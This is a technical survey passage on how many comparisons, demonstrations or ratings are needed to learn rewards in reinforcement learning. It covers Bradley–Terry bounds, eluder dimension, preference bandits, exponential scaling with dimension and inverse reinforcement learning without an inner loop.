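| Noiseless | Chosen | d log(1/ε) | Width of the interval for each ratio of weights |
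| Noiseless | Random | d/ε | Share of new comparisons answered wrongly |
| Bradley–Terry | Any fixed set | d/ε² | Error in the norm given by M |

The dependence on ε becomes much worse from the first row to the last, while the dependence on d stays linear. However, the error in the norm given by M does not fully reflect how many comparisons are needed to estimate the individual weights. Suppose there are 100 features with weights so small that all answers are close to coin tosses. If each comparison varies one feature by 1, estimating one weight with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 comparisons, and estimating all 100 weights takes about 40,000. If every comparison instead varies all 100 features by 1 in random directions, 40,000 comparisons give standard errors of about 0.01. The error in the norm given by M is the same in both cases. A person may find it hard, though, to compare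 two trajectories that differ in 100 ways.

Ranking several trajectories at once can save effort. The usual model is Plackett–Luce, in which the person repeatedly picks a favorite from the remaining trajectories, choosing each with probability proportional to the exponential of its return. A learner can fit this model directly or split a ranking of K trajectories into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, as OpenAI did for its language model InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge and that the direct fit has the smaller error for large n. The direct fit was also more accurate in simulations with three features and rankings of four or nine options, and its advantage was larger with nine.

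The same model covers a demonstration if it is treated as a choice among all possible trajectories. But Zhu and colleagues' bound for this case grows with the number of possible trajectories, which can be exponential in the horizon. They attribute part of this growth to their analysis, and the later bound by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour has no such factor.

### Coverage

If a feature has the same sum in both trajectories of every pair, its weight has no effect on the answers, so the learner can't estimate it. The same is true of any combination of features that never differs within a pair. M is zero in that direction, so only the limit B on the length of the weights bounds the error there.

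The delivery robot has this problem even if the technician compares all three courses many times. The feature differences are (4, −2, 0) between the carpet and the hall, (4, 0, 1) between the carpet and staying at the start, and (0, 2, 1) between the hall and staying. All three are perpendicular to (1, 2, −4). Adding 0.2 times this vector to the true weights gives (0.1, 0.1, −0.2). These weights reward carpet and people and penalize delivering parcels. The three courses still have returns of 0.2, 0 and 0, so the technician's answers fit both sets of weights equally well. In a building where the recipient sits next to the start, on bare floor and away from other people, the true weights give a return of 0.6 for handing over the parcel and the other weights give −0.2.

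Partial coverage can also cause problems when the goal is only to find a good policy. Suppose a bad route appears in one of n comparisons, against the best route, which has a return higher by 1. The technician prefers the bad route by mistake 27% of the time. When this happens, the maximum-likelihood estimate gives the bad route as high a return as the limit on the weights allows, and the robot takes it. The other n − 1 comparisons don't help because they don't involve this route. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which the policy based on the maximum-likelihood estimate loses at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1.

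Their remedy is pessimism, as in the algorithm RLP for recorded trajectories. The learner keeps every weight vector within the error bound of ŵ and picks the policy with the best worst-case return. If φ is the vector of expected feature sums of a policy, this worst case is

ŵ · (φ − v) − radius × √( (φ − v)ᵀ (M + λI)⁻¹ (φ − v) ),

where v is a reference vector. It is there because comparisons reveal only differences in return. Suppose there are two options with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature never differs, so no amount of data fixes the return of either option by itself, and with v = 0 the penalty can grow without limit. With v = (1, 0), the penalty applies only to the difference between the options, which the data do cover.

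The square root, evaluated for the optimal policy, is its coverage coefficient Λ. For fixed γ, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most of order Λ√((d + log(1/δ))/n). The data therefore need to cover the optimal policy, but not every other policy. For one-step problems, Zhu and colleagues also prove that every method has a loss of at least order Λ√(d/n) on some problem with this coverage. Bringing the loss below ε takes on the order of Λ²d/ε² comparisons.

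Λ can itself depend on d. If the feature differences have length 1 and spread evenly over d directions, M is the identity matrix divided by d. For a policy at distance 1 from the reference, Λ is then √d, and the requirement becomes d²/ε². This is because fewer comparisons provide much information about any one direction when there are more features.

### Asking only when the candidates disagree

In a new environment, the learner has to explore as well as ask for comparisons. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows how to do both with an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the feedback in this paper consists of comparisons.

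The method places an interface between the algorithm and the person. The interface keeps a set of candidate rewards and a fixed reference trajectory. When the algorithm needs the return of a new trajectory, the interface computes how much that return exceeds the reference's under each candidate. If these differences are nearly equal, it gives the algorithm their shared value without asking the person. Otherwise, it asks the person to compare the two trajectories many times, converts the share of votes into a difference in return, and discards the candidates that are a poor fit to the estimates so far. The algorithm has to tolerate small errors in the returns, and many existing algorithms do.

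How many trajectories require a question depends on the eluder dimension of the set of candidate rewards. This is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each new input can still reveal a disagreement that the earlier ones did not. More precisely, for some ε′ of at least ε, each input xᵢ must have two functions f and g in the set with

√( Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (f(xⱼ) − g(xⱼ))² ) ≤ ε′ and |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| ≥ ε′.

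For linear rewards, the eluder dimension is of order d, up to a logarithmic factor. If two linear functions agree exactly on d linearly independent inputs, they agree on every input. Allowing a small disagreement lengthens the sequence only by a logarithmic factor.

The total number of comparisons is of order D²/(α²g²), up to logarithmic factors. D is the eluder dimension, g is the error in the returns that the algorithm tolerates, and α, like γ above, is the smallest slope of the function that turns a difference in return into a probability. One factor of D comes from the number of trajectories that require comparisons, and the other comes from the precision required for each trajectory. The number of episodes in the environment is the same as for the original algorithm.

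On this basis, Wang and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. That is fair for exploration, but learning the reward can still require many comparisons. For a reward table with H = 10, S = 100, A = 4 and ε = 0.1, the bounds give 4 × 10⁷ episodes and 1.6 × 10⁹ comparisons of single steps, before the factor 1/α², which is at least 16 under the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward is linear in ten features, the number of comparisons falls to 10⁶ before the same factor. Reducing the number of reward parameters therefore saves human effort even when the environment is just as hard to explore. Wang and colleagues also modify the internals of one algorithm, which reduces the dependence on D from cubic to linear for comparisons of whole trajectories. The bound then also contains the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards and a term for learning the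 transition probabilities.

The reduction requires a known link between returns and votes. Suppose a person prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 in 70% of cases, 2 to 3 in 80%, and 1 to 3 in 90.3%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the returns are 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Wang and colleagues give another link function that fits the same votes with returns of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble with a 61% chance of outcome 1 and a 39% chance of outcome 3 is worth −0.024 in the first case and 0.005 in the second, so the learner should decline it in one case and accept it in the other. (The printed proof has the two chances the wrong way round.)

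### Learning while the options count

In some applications, people also use the options they compare. For example, a recommender system may show a user two films to learn which one they prefer, but both films should be good. Theorists call the one-step version of this problem a preference-based bandit. The learner's regret is the difference between the best option's reward and the average reward of the two options shown, summed over all rounds.

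*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) proposes GINOP, an algorithm that picks both options together by maximising the sum of their estimated rewards plus the uncertainty about the difference between those rewards. This uncertainty is zero for two identical options, so the algorithm favours pairs whose comparison would give information about which option is better.

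For rewards linear in d features, they prove that the regret after T comparisons is at most of order

d√T + κd³,

up to logarithmic factors. Here κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the logistic function, so it is exponential in the range of rewards but not in d. Earlier algorithms for linear rewards had bounds of order κd√T. The new leading term matches a known lower bound of order d√T and doesn't contain κ because good options have similar rewards. When the learner compares two of them, the difference is near zero, where the logistic function is steepest and the share of votes responds most strongly to a change in reward.

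The average regret per comparison falls below ε after on the order of d²/ε² + κd³/ε comparisons. If rewards lie between −5 and 5, κ is about 22,000. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the first term is 10,000 and the second is 220 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The older bound gives about 5 × 10¹² comparisons, so the improvement is large, but the second term still determines the total, even though it is lower-order in 1/ε. The claim that comparisons are as efficient as direct rewards therefore applies only when the number of comparisons, T, is very large.

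Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove their result for general classes of rewards by changing the definition of the eluder dimension. The usual definition measures disagreement by squared differences, which leads to a factor of κ in this setting. Their definition measures past disagreement by the loss in likelihood and weights new disagreement by the local slope of the logistic function. For linear rewards, the new dimension is still of order d, up to a logarithmic factor. In simulations with ten features, 30 options and 2,000 comparisons, averaged over 20 runs, GINOP had lower regret than three earlier algorithms for linear rewards. With κ = 22,000, the theorem gives no guarantee after so few comparisons.

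### Choosing questions in practice

Researchers had tested active queries, which the learner chooses for their information, well before these bounds. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues introduced a driving simulator in which the learner synthesised pairs of trajectories to rule out as much of the space of weights as possible. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a learner should ask only about differences that affect which policy is best. If every plausible policy collects the cherry, the learner need not ask how much the person likes cherries.

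Lindner and colleagues' method, IDRL, samples rewards from the current probability distribution over rewards and finds a good policy for each. It then picks the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain and selects the question expected to reduce this uncertainty the most. In the driving simulator, they drew 200 linear rewards at random, computed a policy for each, and allowed any of the 19,900 pairs of policies as a question. A program answered the questions according to a hidden reward. Over 30 runs, IDRL found better policies with fewer questions than the alternatives, but its lead over a method that maximised information about the reward itself was small. They also tried the volume criterion of Sadigh and colleagues, which often got stuck.

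The differences were larger in a task where a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. Here the program rated single clips instead of comparing pairs. The table shows the learned policy's regret (lower is better) after 20 ratings.

| Choice of questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
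| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Maximising information about the whole reward was no better than asking at random, because it led to questions about parts of the corridor that didn't matter for the policy. IDRL found much better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward overall. Lindner and colleagues warn that the learned reward may therefore not transfer well to other environments. IDRL took about 40 hours per run, compared with two or three for the other methods. When it computed its candidate policies only once, at the beginning, the regret rose to 7.6 and 12.

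In a larger test, the learner trained a neural network on 1,400 simulated comparisons in each of eight standard movement tasks, with five runs per task. IDRL learned faster on average, but in a few tasks it did worse than asking random questions. None of these experiments varied the number of features systematically or used human answers, so they provide little evidence about how the number of questions grows with d or how well the method handles the mistakes people make.

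### Ratings or differences

If people give numerical ratings, a learner can predict the ratings or the differences between them. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches when each rating is the sum of a reward the learner can represent, an arbitrary shift that depends only on the context, and noise. The context could be a prompt for a language model or, for the delivery robot, a building whose occupants rate everything generously. Subtracting one rating from another in the same context removes the shift.

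For example, suppose occupants in each building rate two routes, and a single feature has the values 10 and 11. If all ratings are 5 points too high, a learner that fits the ratings directly overestimates the weight by about 0.48, regardless of the number of buildings. Fitting the difference between the two ratings avoids this error, but the feature values differ by only 1, so the variance of the estimate is about 440 times as large. Adding a constant feature would also absorb this shift, but it would not absorb a shift that is correlated with the features across buildings.

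Lee and colleagues prove bounds that show the same trade-off for linear rewards. They measure the squared error of the predicted reward after subtracting its average within each context. With N ratings of noise variance σ², both bounds have a term that grows linearly with dimension. This term is σ²d/N for ratings and σ²d′/N for differences, where d′ ≤ d is the number of directions in which the features vary within a context. The bound for ratings also includes an error from the shift that doesn't vanish with more data. The bound for differences doesn't include this error, but it has another term that is large when the features barely vary within a context. That term falls as 1/N², so it matters most when there are few ratings.

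For a finite set of candidate rewards, both bounds depend on the logarithm of the number of candidates, and fitting differences compares more favourably with fitting ratings. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the learner that fits ratings fails to find a good policy, while the loss of the one that fits differences falls roughly as 1/√N. In the earlier experiments they review, pairwise training improved mathematical reasoning and the ordering of speech recordings by quality, but neither approach was consistently better on Atari games. When ratings are already available and contexts shift them only slightly, converting them into comparisons can therefore increase the number of samples needed.

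## When the cost grows exponentially with dimension and when it does not

For linear rewards, the bounds on the amount of data do not grow exponentially with the reward dimension d, because they depend only on the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, which is exponential in d. For some classes of rewards and some kinds of feedback, the data requirement does grow exponentially, but often with the input dimension p or the number of state variables rather than with d.

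### Counting candidates

For linear rewards with a weight vector of length at most 1, we can bound the covering number by comparing volumes. Choose weight vectors in the unit ball one at a time, each more than ε away from all the earlier ones, until no more fit. Every vector in the unit ball is then within ε of a chosen one, so the balls of radius ε around the chosen vectors cover it. The balls of radius ε/2 around them don't overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. Their number is therefore at most

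((1 + ε/2) / (ε/2))ᵈ = (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ.

A similar comparison shows that any cover needs at least (1/ε)ᵈ balls, so the number of balls must grow exponentially with d. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the upper bound is 21¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10¹³. But specifying one of that many candidates takes only 44 bits, so 44 answers would be enough if each halved the number of candidates left.

Random questions are less efficient, but the number needed still depends on the logarithm. Suppose that the true reward is one of N candidates, that the person never makes a mistake, and that a candidate is bad if it would get more than a share η of new comparisons wrong. A bad candidate agrees with n random answers with probability at most (1 − η)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−ηn). The probability that any bad candidate survives is therefore at most N e^(−ηn), and this falls below δ once

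n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / η.

The table uses η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The last column is the time needed to check every candidate at a million per second.

| d | Candidates | Bits | Random comparisons | Time to check all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 44 | 335 | 193 days |
| 20 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 88 | 639 | 9 × 10¹² years |
| 100 | 1.7 × 10¹³² | 439 | 3,075 | 5 × 10¹¹⁸ years |

Enumerating the candidates therefore takes exponential computation but not exponential data. For linear rewards, the learner can avoid the exponential computation too, by solving a linear programme if the answers are noiseless or minimising a convex loss if they are noisy.

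As a rule of thumb, the number of answers needed is the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by the information in one answer. This ratio can grow exponentially if the logarithm does, or if the information per answer shrinks exponentially.

### Smooth rewards of free shape

If the reward can be any smooth function of p inputs, the logarithm of the covering number grows exponentially with p. A function has smoothness α = 1, or is Lipschitz, if its values at two inputs differ by at most a constant times the distance between them. A larger α means higher derivatives are also bounded.

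Suppose each input lies between 0 and 1, and divide the space of inputs into small cubes with sides of length h. There are h⁻ᵖ of these cells. In each cell the reward can have a bump that points either up or down, and smoothness α allows a height of about h^α. A learner that gets many of the signs wrong has an error of about h^α. To bring the error below ε = h^α, it must therefore get most of the ε^(−p/α) signs right. If each observation has noise of about 1, it takes on the order of 1/ε² observations in a cell to tell a bump of height ε from a dip. In total, the learner needs

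n ≈ ε^(−p/α) · ε⁻² = ε^(−(2 + p/α)), or equivalently, error ≈ n^(−α/(2α + p)).

Standard estimators of smooth functions achieve this rate, so it can't be improved except by constants and logarithmic factors. For a Lipschitz reward and an error of 0.1, there are 10ᵖ cells with 100 observations each, for a total of 10^(p+2) samples.

This is consistent with the polynomial bounds for linear rewards. If we treat each cell as a feature, then d = 10ᵖ and the required number of samples scales as d/ε², the same rate as for Bradley–Terry comparisons. The number of samples is therefore linear in d and exponential in p.

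Choosing the comparisons cleverly doesn't help much. To get 90% of the signs right, a learner needs at least 0.53 bits per sign. A comparison provides at most one bit, so the learner needs at least 0.53 × 10ᵖ comparisons. A demonstration with 50 steps and four possible actions per step provides at most 100 bits, so the number of demonstrations can be 100 times smaller, but it still grows exponentially with p. These limits apply to a learner that has to recover the reward everywhere. A learner that only has to behave well needs the signs only in the parts of the space that a good policy might visit.

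Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove an upper bound on the error of neural networks trained on human choices. The person chooses between two state–action pairs and a fixed reference pair, whose reward is set to 0 to fix the constant that choices alone leave undetermined. For a reward that depends on p features, the error falls as n^(−α/(2α + 2p)), up to logarithmic factors. At this rate, learning a Lipschitz reward (α = 1) to an error of 0.1 takes about 10^(2p+2) choices. The faster rate in their theorem, n^(−α/(2α + p)), applies to the transition data.

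| p | α = 1 | α = 5 | Upper bound of Li and colleagues, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 250 | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 10¹² | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| 100 | 10¹⁰² | 10²² | 10²⁰² |

Since theirs is an upper bound, it doesn't by itself show that any method needs exponentially many samples, but the argument with the bumps does. The table also shows that, with ten inputs, a smoother reward with α = 5 takes a hundred million times fewer samples than a Lipschitz reward.

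Reward models for language models depend on an assumption of this kind. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with a public arena where people compare chatbots. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes on the order of N log N comparisons, or about 630 for the arena's 130 chatbots, and the arena had more than 1.7 million. When developers train a reward model, they typically have each response compared only once, which gives N/2 comparisons for N responses. That is too few to estimate a separate score for each response, and separate scores would not cover new responses. The model must instead predict the score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and the response.

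Sun and colleagues prove an upper bound for neural networks that do this. With their regularity constant set to 1, their bound on the prediction error falls as n^(−2β/(2β + p)), up to logarithmic factors, where β is the smoothness and p is the number of coordinates in the embedding. This error behaves like a squared error, so the rate agrees with the one derived above. For β = 2 and p = 1,000, the exponent is −4/1,004, and reducing the bound tenfold takes about 10²⁵¹ times as many comparisons. Smoothness alone therefore can't explain why reward models work with the data developers have, and the rewards they learn must have more structure.

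### A reward that is zero almost everywhere

Data can also grow exponentially in d itself, even if the reward has only d parameters. Suppose a unit vector x with d coordinates describes each outcome, and the reward is

r(x) = max(0, w · x − 1/2),

where w is an unknown unit vector. The reward is positive only in a cap of the sphere, the region within 60° of w. In any other comparison both rewards are 0, so a person who has to choose might as well toss a coin.

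The cap contains a tiny share of the sphere when d is large. To see this, draw a line from the centre of the sphere to every point of the cap. These lines fill a cone with a rounded end, and the cone's share of the unit ball equals the cap's share of the sphere. The whole cone fits inside a ball with its centre at w/2 and a radius of √(3/4). The share is therefore at most

(3/4)^(d/2) ≤ e^(−d/8).

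For d = 100, this is less than four in a million.

A learner that chooses its own questions has the same problem. By symmetry, each outcome it tries lies in the cap for at most a share e^(−d/8) of directions w. After n comparisons of two outcomes each, it has tried an outcome in the cap for at most a share 2n e^(−d/8) of directions. If every direction is equally likely, it needs at least e^(d/8)/4 comparisons to have an even chance of trying any outcome with a positive reward. This is about 67,000 comparisons for d = 100 and 18 billion for d = 200. With the linear reward w · x on the same sphere and noiseless answers, 793 chosen questions would be enough for d = 100 to estimate the direction by halving the range of each ratio of weights six times.

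The logarithm of the number of candidates is about the same for both rewards, but every comparison gives information about w with the linear reward, while almost none does with the cap reward. A learner that assumes the reward is 0 everywhere predicts nearly all random comparisons as well as possible, so finding the cap requires η to be smaller than the cap's share of the sphere. The bound (ln N + ln(1/δ))/η still holds, but it is no longer useful because 1/η is exponential in d.

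The eluder dimension, which determines the number of comparisons in Wang and colleagues' method, is also exponential in d for these rewards. We can pick at least e^(d/8) outcomes that are all more than 60° apart, because each one rules out at most a fraction e^(−d/8) of the sphere. The reward centred on any of these outcomes is 0 at all the others, so two rewards can agree on all the earlier outcomes and still differ on the next one.

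A demonstration avoids this problem. An optimal expert who can reach any outcome goes to x = w, where the reward is highest, and this one choice shows the learner all d coordinates of w. Finding w by comparing outcomes is very slow when all of them are poor, because each comparison reveals little about where w is. Comparing a few good outcomes with ordinary ones would save most of the search, but somebody has to supply the good ones.

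### Large differences in return

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer also contains little information when one trajectory is much better than the other. If the learner compares the same two trajectories n times at β = 1, and their returns differ by G, its estimate of G has a variance of about

1 / (n σ′(G)) ≈ e^G / n,

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. For G = 10, this is about 22,000/n.

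This slope makes the bounds for comparisons grow exponentially with the range of returns. Whether they are also exponential in d depends on the scale of the weights. Suppose two trajectories can differ by up to 1 in each feature. Their returns can then differ by up to d if each weight can be as large as 1, but only by up to √d if the weight vector has length at most 1.

| d | eᵈ, each weight at most 1 | e^√d, weight vector of length at most 1 |
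|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,000 | 24 |
| 20 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 88 |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 22,000 |

If the designer fixes the largest possible difference in return before adding features, the factor doesn't depend on d at all.

When there are few trajectories to compare, the number of answers needed unavoidably grows exponentially with dimension. Suppose there are only two trajectories, and the first is ahead by 1 in each of d features. The difference in return is d if the weights are all 1, and 1.1d if they are all 1.1. For d = 10, distinguishing these differences, 10 and 11, with about 90% reliability takes on the order of 200,000 answers. This number grows at least as fast as eᵈ, even though the reward is linear. Which weights are correct doesn't affect the choice between the two trajectories, but it can determine whether a gamble involving them is worth taking.

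A learner can do much better if it also has intermediate trajectories, each with a return 1 higher than the one before. It can then compare neighbours and add up the estimated differences. With n answers spread evenly over the G steps, the variance of the estimated total is G²/(0.197n), which grows quadratically with G instead of exponentially. For G = 10, the variance is 509/n instead of 22,000/n, and for G = 20 it is about 2,000/n instead of 4.9 × 10⁸/n.

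Algorithms that explore on their own don't necessarily find such comparisons. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that all earlier guarantees for a family of exploration algorithms grow exponentially with R_max, the scale of the reward. For language models, one response is often clearly better than another, which implies a large R_max and makes the guarantees vacuous. Xie and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that the exponential factor might be unavoidable. The 2025 paper refutes this conjecture with SE-POPO, which it presents as the first algorithm to avoid the factor. It also attributes the factor in the earlier results to the algorithms themselves, not just to loose analysis. The result applies to learners that can choose what to compare. No algorithm can recover the missing information from a fixed dataset that contains only one-sided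 comparisons.

### Many state variables

A bound that is polynomial in the number of states S can be exponential in the number of state variables, because b on/off variables give S = 2ᵇ states. If the delivery robot's building has 20 doors that can each be open or shut, the robot's problem grows from 1,000 states to about a billion. Metelli and colleagues' lower bound for the whole feasible set grows as S², so adding the doors multiplies that bound by about 10¹².

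The reward's share of this cost depends on how the variables interact. If each variable adds its own amount to the reward, there are b weights. If pairs of variables can also have a joint effect, as when a robot should avoid the carpet only if it is wet, each pair adds one more weight. A full table has a separate weight for every combination of values. For b = 30, the number of weights in each case is as follows.

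| Variables that can interact | Reward dimension d |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Up to two | 465 |
| Up to three | 4,525 |
| All | 1.07 × 10⁹ |

If a reward depends on b variables and at most m of them interact at a time, the number of weights grows as bᵐ, which is polynomial in b for fixed m. The bounds for linear rewards then apply with d equal to this number of weights. Limiting interactions therefore avoids the exponential growth in b that occurs when the reward is a table. But exploration can still take exponentially many episodes in b if nothing is known about the structure of the transition probabilities.

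### Published claims of exponential cost

Two papers about aligning AI with human values make claims that resemble an exponential lower bound for reward learning. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies N agents, both people and AI systems, who exchange messages about M objectives. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each of D states. The agents start with different information and prior beliefs, and must reach expected values that differ by at most ε.

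Nayebi proves that, in the worst case, every protocol has to exchange on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits. For 100 objectives, two agents and ε = 0.01, this is about 2,700 bits, ignoring constants. For a narrower class of protocols, in which each bit can change the likelihoods only by a constant factor and the agents first establish a common prior, the bound becomes

M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart the prior beliefs are. The first bound is linear in M and the second is linear in both M and D. They become exponential only if M or D is itself exponential in something else. For example, if 30 binary variables describe the state, D is about 10⁹, and with ν = 0.5 the second bound is about 2 × 10¹¹ bits.

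These bounds measure communication, not the number of demonstrations or comparisons. The agents know the objectives and disagree only about their expected values, so they don't have to infer an unknown reward. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people need to agree on a short list. The linear bound supports this only if the number of values is enormous, since 100 values require only ten times as much communication as ten. The conclusion about agents that learn from samples is closer to reward learning. When there are many states and few samples, these agents miss rare states with large losses, much as comparisons miss the cap on the sphere.

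The claim by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, is explicitly exponential. They describe a trilemma in which no method based on human feedback can represent diverse values, resist disturbances and run in polynomial time. According to their formula, achieving the first two takes at least on the order of

κ · 2ᶜ / (ε² n δ)

operations, where c is the number of dimensions of the context, ε the error in representing people's values and δ the allowed probability of failure under disturbances. The variable in the exponent describes the situations in which the system acts, not the reward, and the formula counts operations, not samples.

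According to the abstract, the authors prove this bound, but the paper contains no derivation, and its limitations section refers to "complexity sketches". The closest thing to an argument is a sample requirement proportional to the number of people times the number of possible disturbances, and a remark that finding the worst disturbance is NP-hard in general. The requirement is linear in each number. The formula also has n in the denominator. If n is the size of the population, as it is elsewhere in the paper, serving more people would take fewer operations, the opposite of what the paper argues.

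The paper's definitions also require much less than its conclusion suggests. A policy is representative if its estimated value is within ε of the average over the population. If values lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 18,400 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate this average for one policy to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the population is. A policy is robust if it performs acceptably with probability at least 1 − δ over random disturbances. For δ = 0.001, about 3,000 random tests without a failure would show this with the same confidence. Finding a policy that passes could still be hard, but the definitions don't imply exponential complexity. The argument for intractability requires the policy to perform acceptably under the worst disturbance instead of random ones, which is stricter.

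Even if the formula is correct, it doesn't always imply an impractical amount of computation. With κ = 1, c = 50, a million people, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, it gives about 10¹⁶ operations, the lower end of the range that Sahoo and colleagues mention. A processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would finish in about 11 seconds.

Neither paper nor any of the results on linear rewards discussed above gives a lower bound exponential in d for rewards that are linear in d known features. In several settings no such bound is possible, because a method has been proven to succeed with a number of samples polynomial in d. An exponential lower bound for linear rewards has to drop one of the assumptions behind the polynomial bounds, as the example with only two trajectories does by letting the range of returns grow with d.

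### Reducing the dimension

When the reward has no fixed functional form, the usual remedy is to assume that the data have a low intrinsic dimension k, meaning that they lie on or near a k-dimensional surface within the p-dimensional space. Suppose the delivery robot learns from 4,096-pixel camera images in a building where nothing else moves. Its position and heading determine the image, so k = 3. Learning a Lipschitz reward to within an error of 0.1 then takes on the order of 10⁵ samples instead of 10⁴⁰⁹⁸. Each person who walks through the camera's view adds at least two dimensions.

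Li and colleagues prove that a neural network can take advantage of such a surface even when the surface isn't known in advance. In their bound for transition data, k replaces p in the exponent, and p remains only in a term of order √(p/n). With p = 4,096 pixels, √(p/n) falls to 0.1 at about 410,000 samples.

They also assume that the reward depends on the state and action through q smooth features, and they give a rate for learning the reward that depends only on q. Taken literally, this rate cannot hold in general, because every smooth reward has this form with q = 1, with the reward itself as the only feature. Learning a Lipschitz reward to an error of 0.1 would then take about 10⁴ choices for any k, but by the bump argument it takes 10^(k+2). The rate is plausible if the features are already known or are much smoother than the reward, for instance if a language model has learned them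 from other data. In that case, the effort of finding the features is part of the earlier training.

Leaving out dimensions also makes the reward less accurate. Suppose the true reward has 1,000 features with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each comparison randomly raises or lowers each feature by 1. If the learner keeps only the k features with the largest weights, the squared error from the missing ones is about 1/k − 1/1,000. Each estimated weight adds about 5/n, where n is the number of comparisons.

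| Comparisons n | Best k | Squared error with best k | Squared error with all 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 45 | 0.044 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 447 | 0.0035 | 0.005 |

Dropping 955 features reduces the error by a factor of 11 with 10,000 comparisons but makes little difference with a million. This calculation assumes prior knowledge of which features matter most. If the learner drops an important one, more comparisons can't correct the resulting error.

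More dimensions also can't remove disagreement between people. Suppose three technicians rank routes A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single reward fits these shares. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each share implies a difference in return of log 2, so the three differences around the cycle add up to 3 log 2, but for any single reward they must add up to 0.

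Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle like this to separate two sources of error. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same, and the agreement cost comes from pooled preferences that no reward can fit. Their sum is a reward model's entire excess loss compared with knowing the shares exactly. If the robot's representation can't distinguish A from C, the pooled preferences between the routes it can distinguish are evenly split, so the agreement cost is 0 and the embedding loss is 0.057 per comparison of two different routes. If the representation distinguishes all three routes, the embedding loss is 0, but the best reward still has to give all of them the same value, so the agreement cost is 0.057. The richer representation therefore doesn't reduce the total error.

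In experiments with synthetic preferences and with people's ratings of jokes and sushi, Dong and colleagues found that the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added dimensions, and that the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. But if each representation keeps everything in the previous one, the best achievable total can't rise, because every earlier reward remains available. A rise must therefore come from an imperfect fit, from limits on the rewards considered, or from representations that discard earlier distinctions, so it doesn't show that the extra information is itself harmful. The agreement cost remains even with a perfect fit and unlimited data, and reducing it takes something other than a single reward, such as a separate reward for each group of people.

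## Methods that skip explicit reward recovery

Learning a policy without recovering an explicit reward can save a lot of computation. Most IRL algorithms adjust a candidate reward in an outer loop and solve a full reinforcement learning problem for each candidate in an inner loop. Methods without an explicit reward avoid the inner loop. They don't necessarily need fewer demonstrations or comparisons, because they estimate a policy from the same data, and a policy can have many more free parameters than a reward.

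### The inner loop

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) describes IRL as a game, much as Syed and Schapire did. An opponent picks the reward under which the learner falls furthest short of the expert, and the learner searches for a policy with a high return under that reward. In the worst case, the number of environment steps this search takes is exponential in the horizon H.

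The proof uses a tree. Every state has A actions, each leading to a new state, so after H steps the learner is at one of Aᴴ leaves. The expert always goes left. Each candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else, so a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns about rewards only by visiting states sees no reward until it reaches that leaf. With two actions, there are about a million leaves for H = 20 and about 10¹⁵ for H = 50.

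A single demonstration shows the whole path to the expert's leaf, so the number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the horizon. A reward table with one entry per leaf of the binary tree has d = 2ᴴ entries, and the search is linear rather than exponential in d. The lower bound applies only to algorithms with this kind of inner loop.

Swamy and colleagues avoid the search by letting the learner start from states that the expert visited. Their algorithm, MMDP, works backwards from the last step. It puts the learner in the expert's second-to-last state, tries the actions there, and picks the one that compares best with the expert's under the least favourable reward. It then repeats this one step earlier, following the choices it has already made for the rest of the episode. In the binary tree with H = 20, two trials at each step are enough, or 40 in total. MMDP still uses rewards, which the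 opponent picks.

The general guarantee is much weaker than this example suggests. At each step, MMDP needs a number of interactions of order

log(|Π||F|/δ) · H³A² / ε²,

where |Π| and |F| are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards. The final loss can be as large as εH². To guarantee a loss below 0.5 in the binary tree, ε has to be 0.5/H², and the total number of interactions, without constants, is then smaller than the number of leaves only if H is above about 57.

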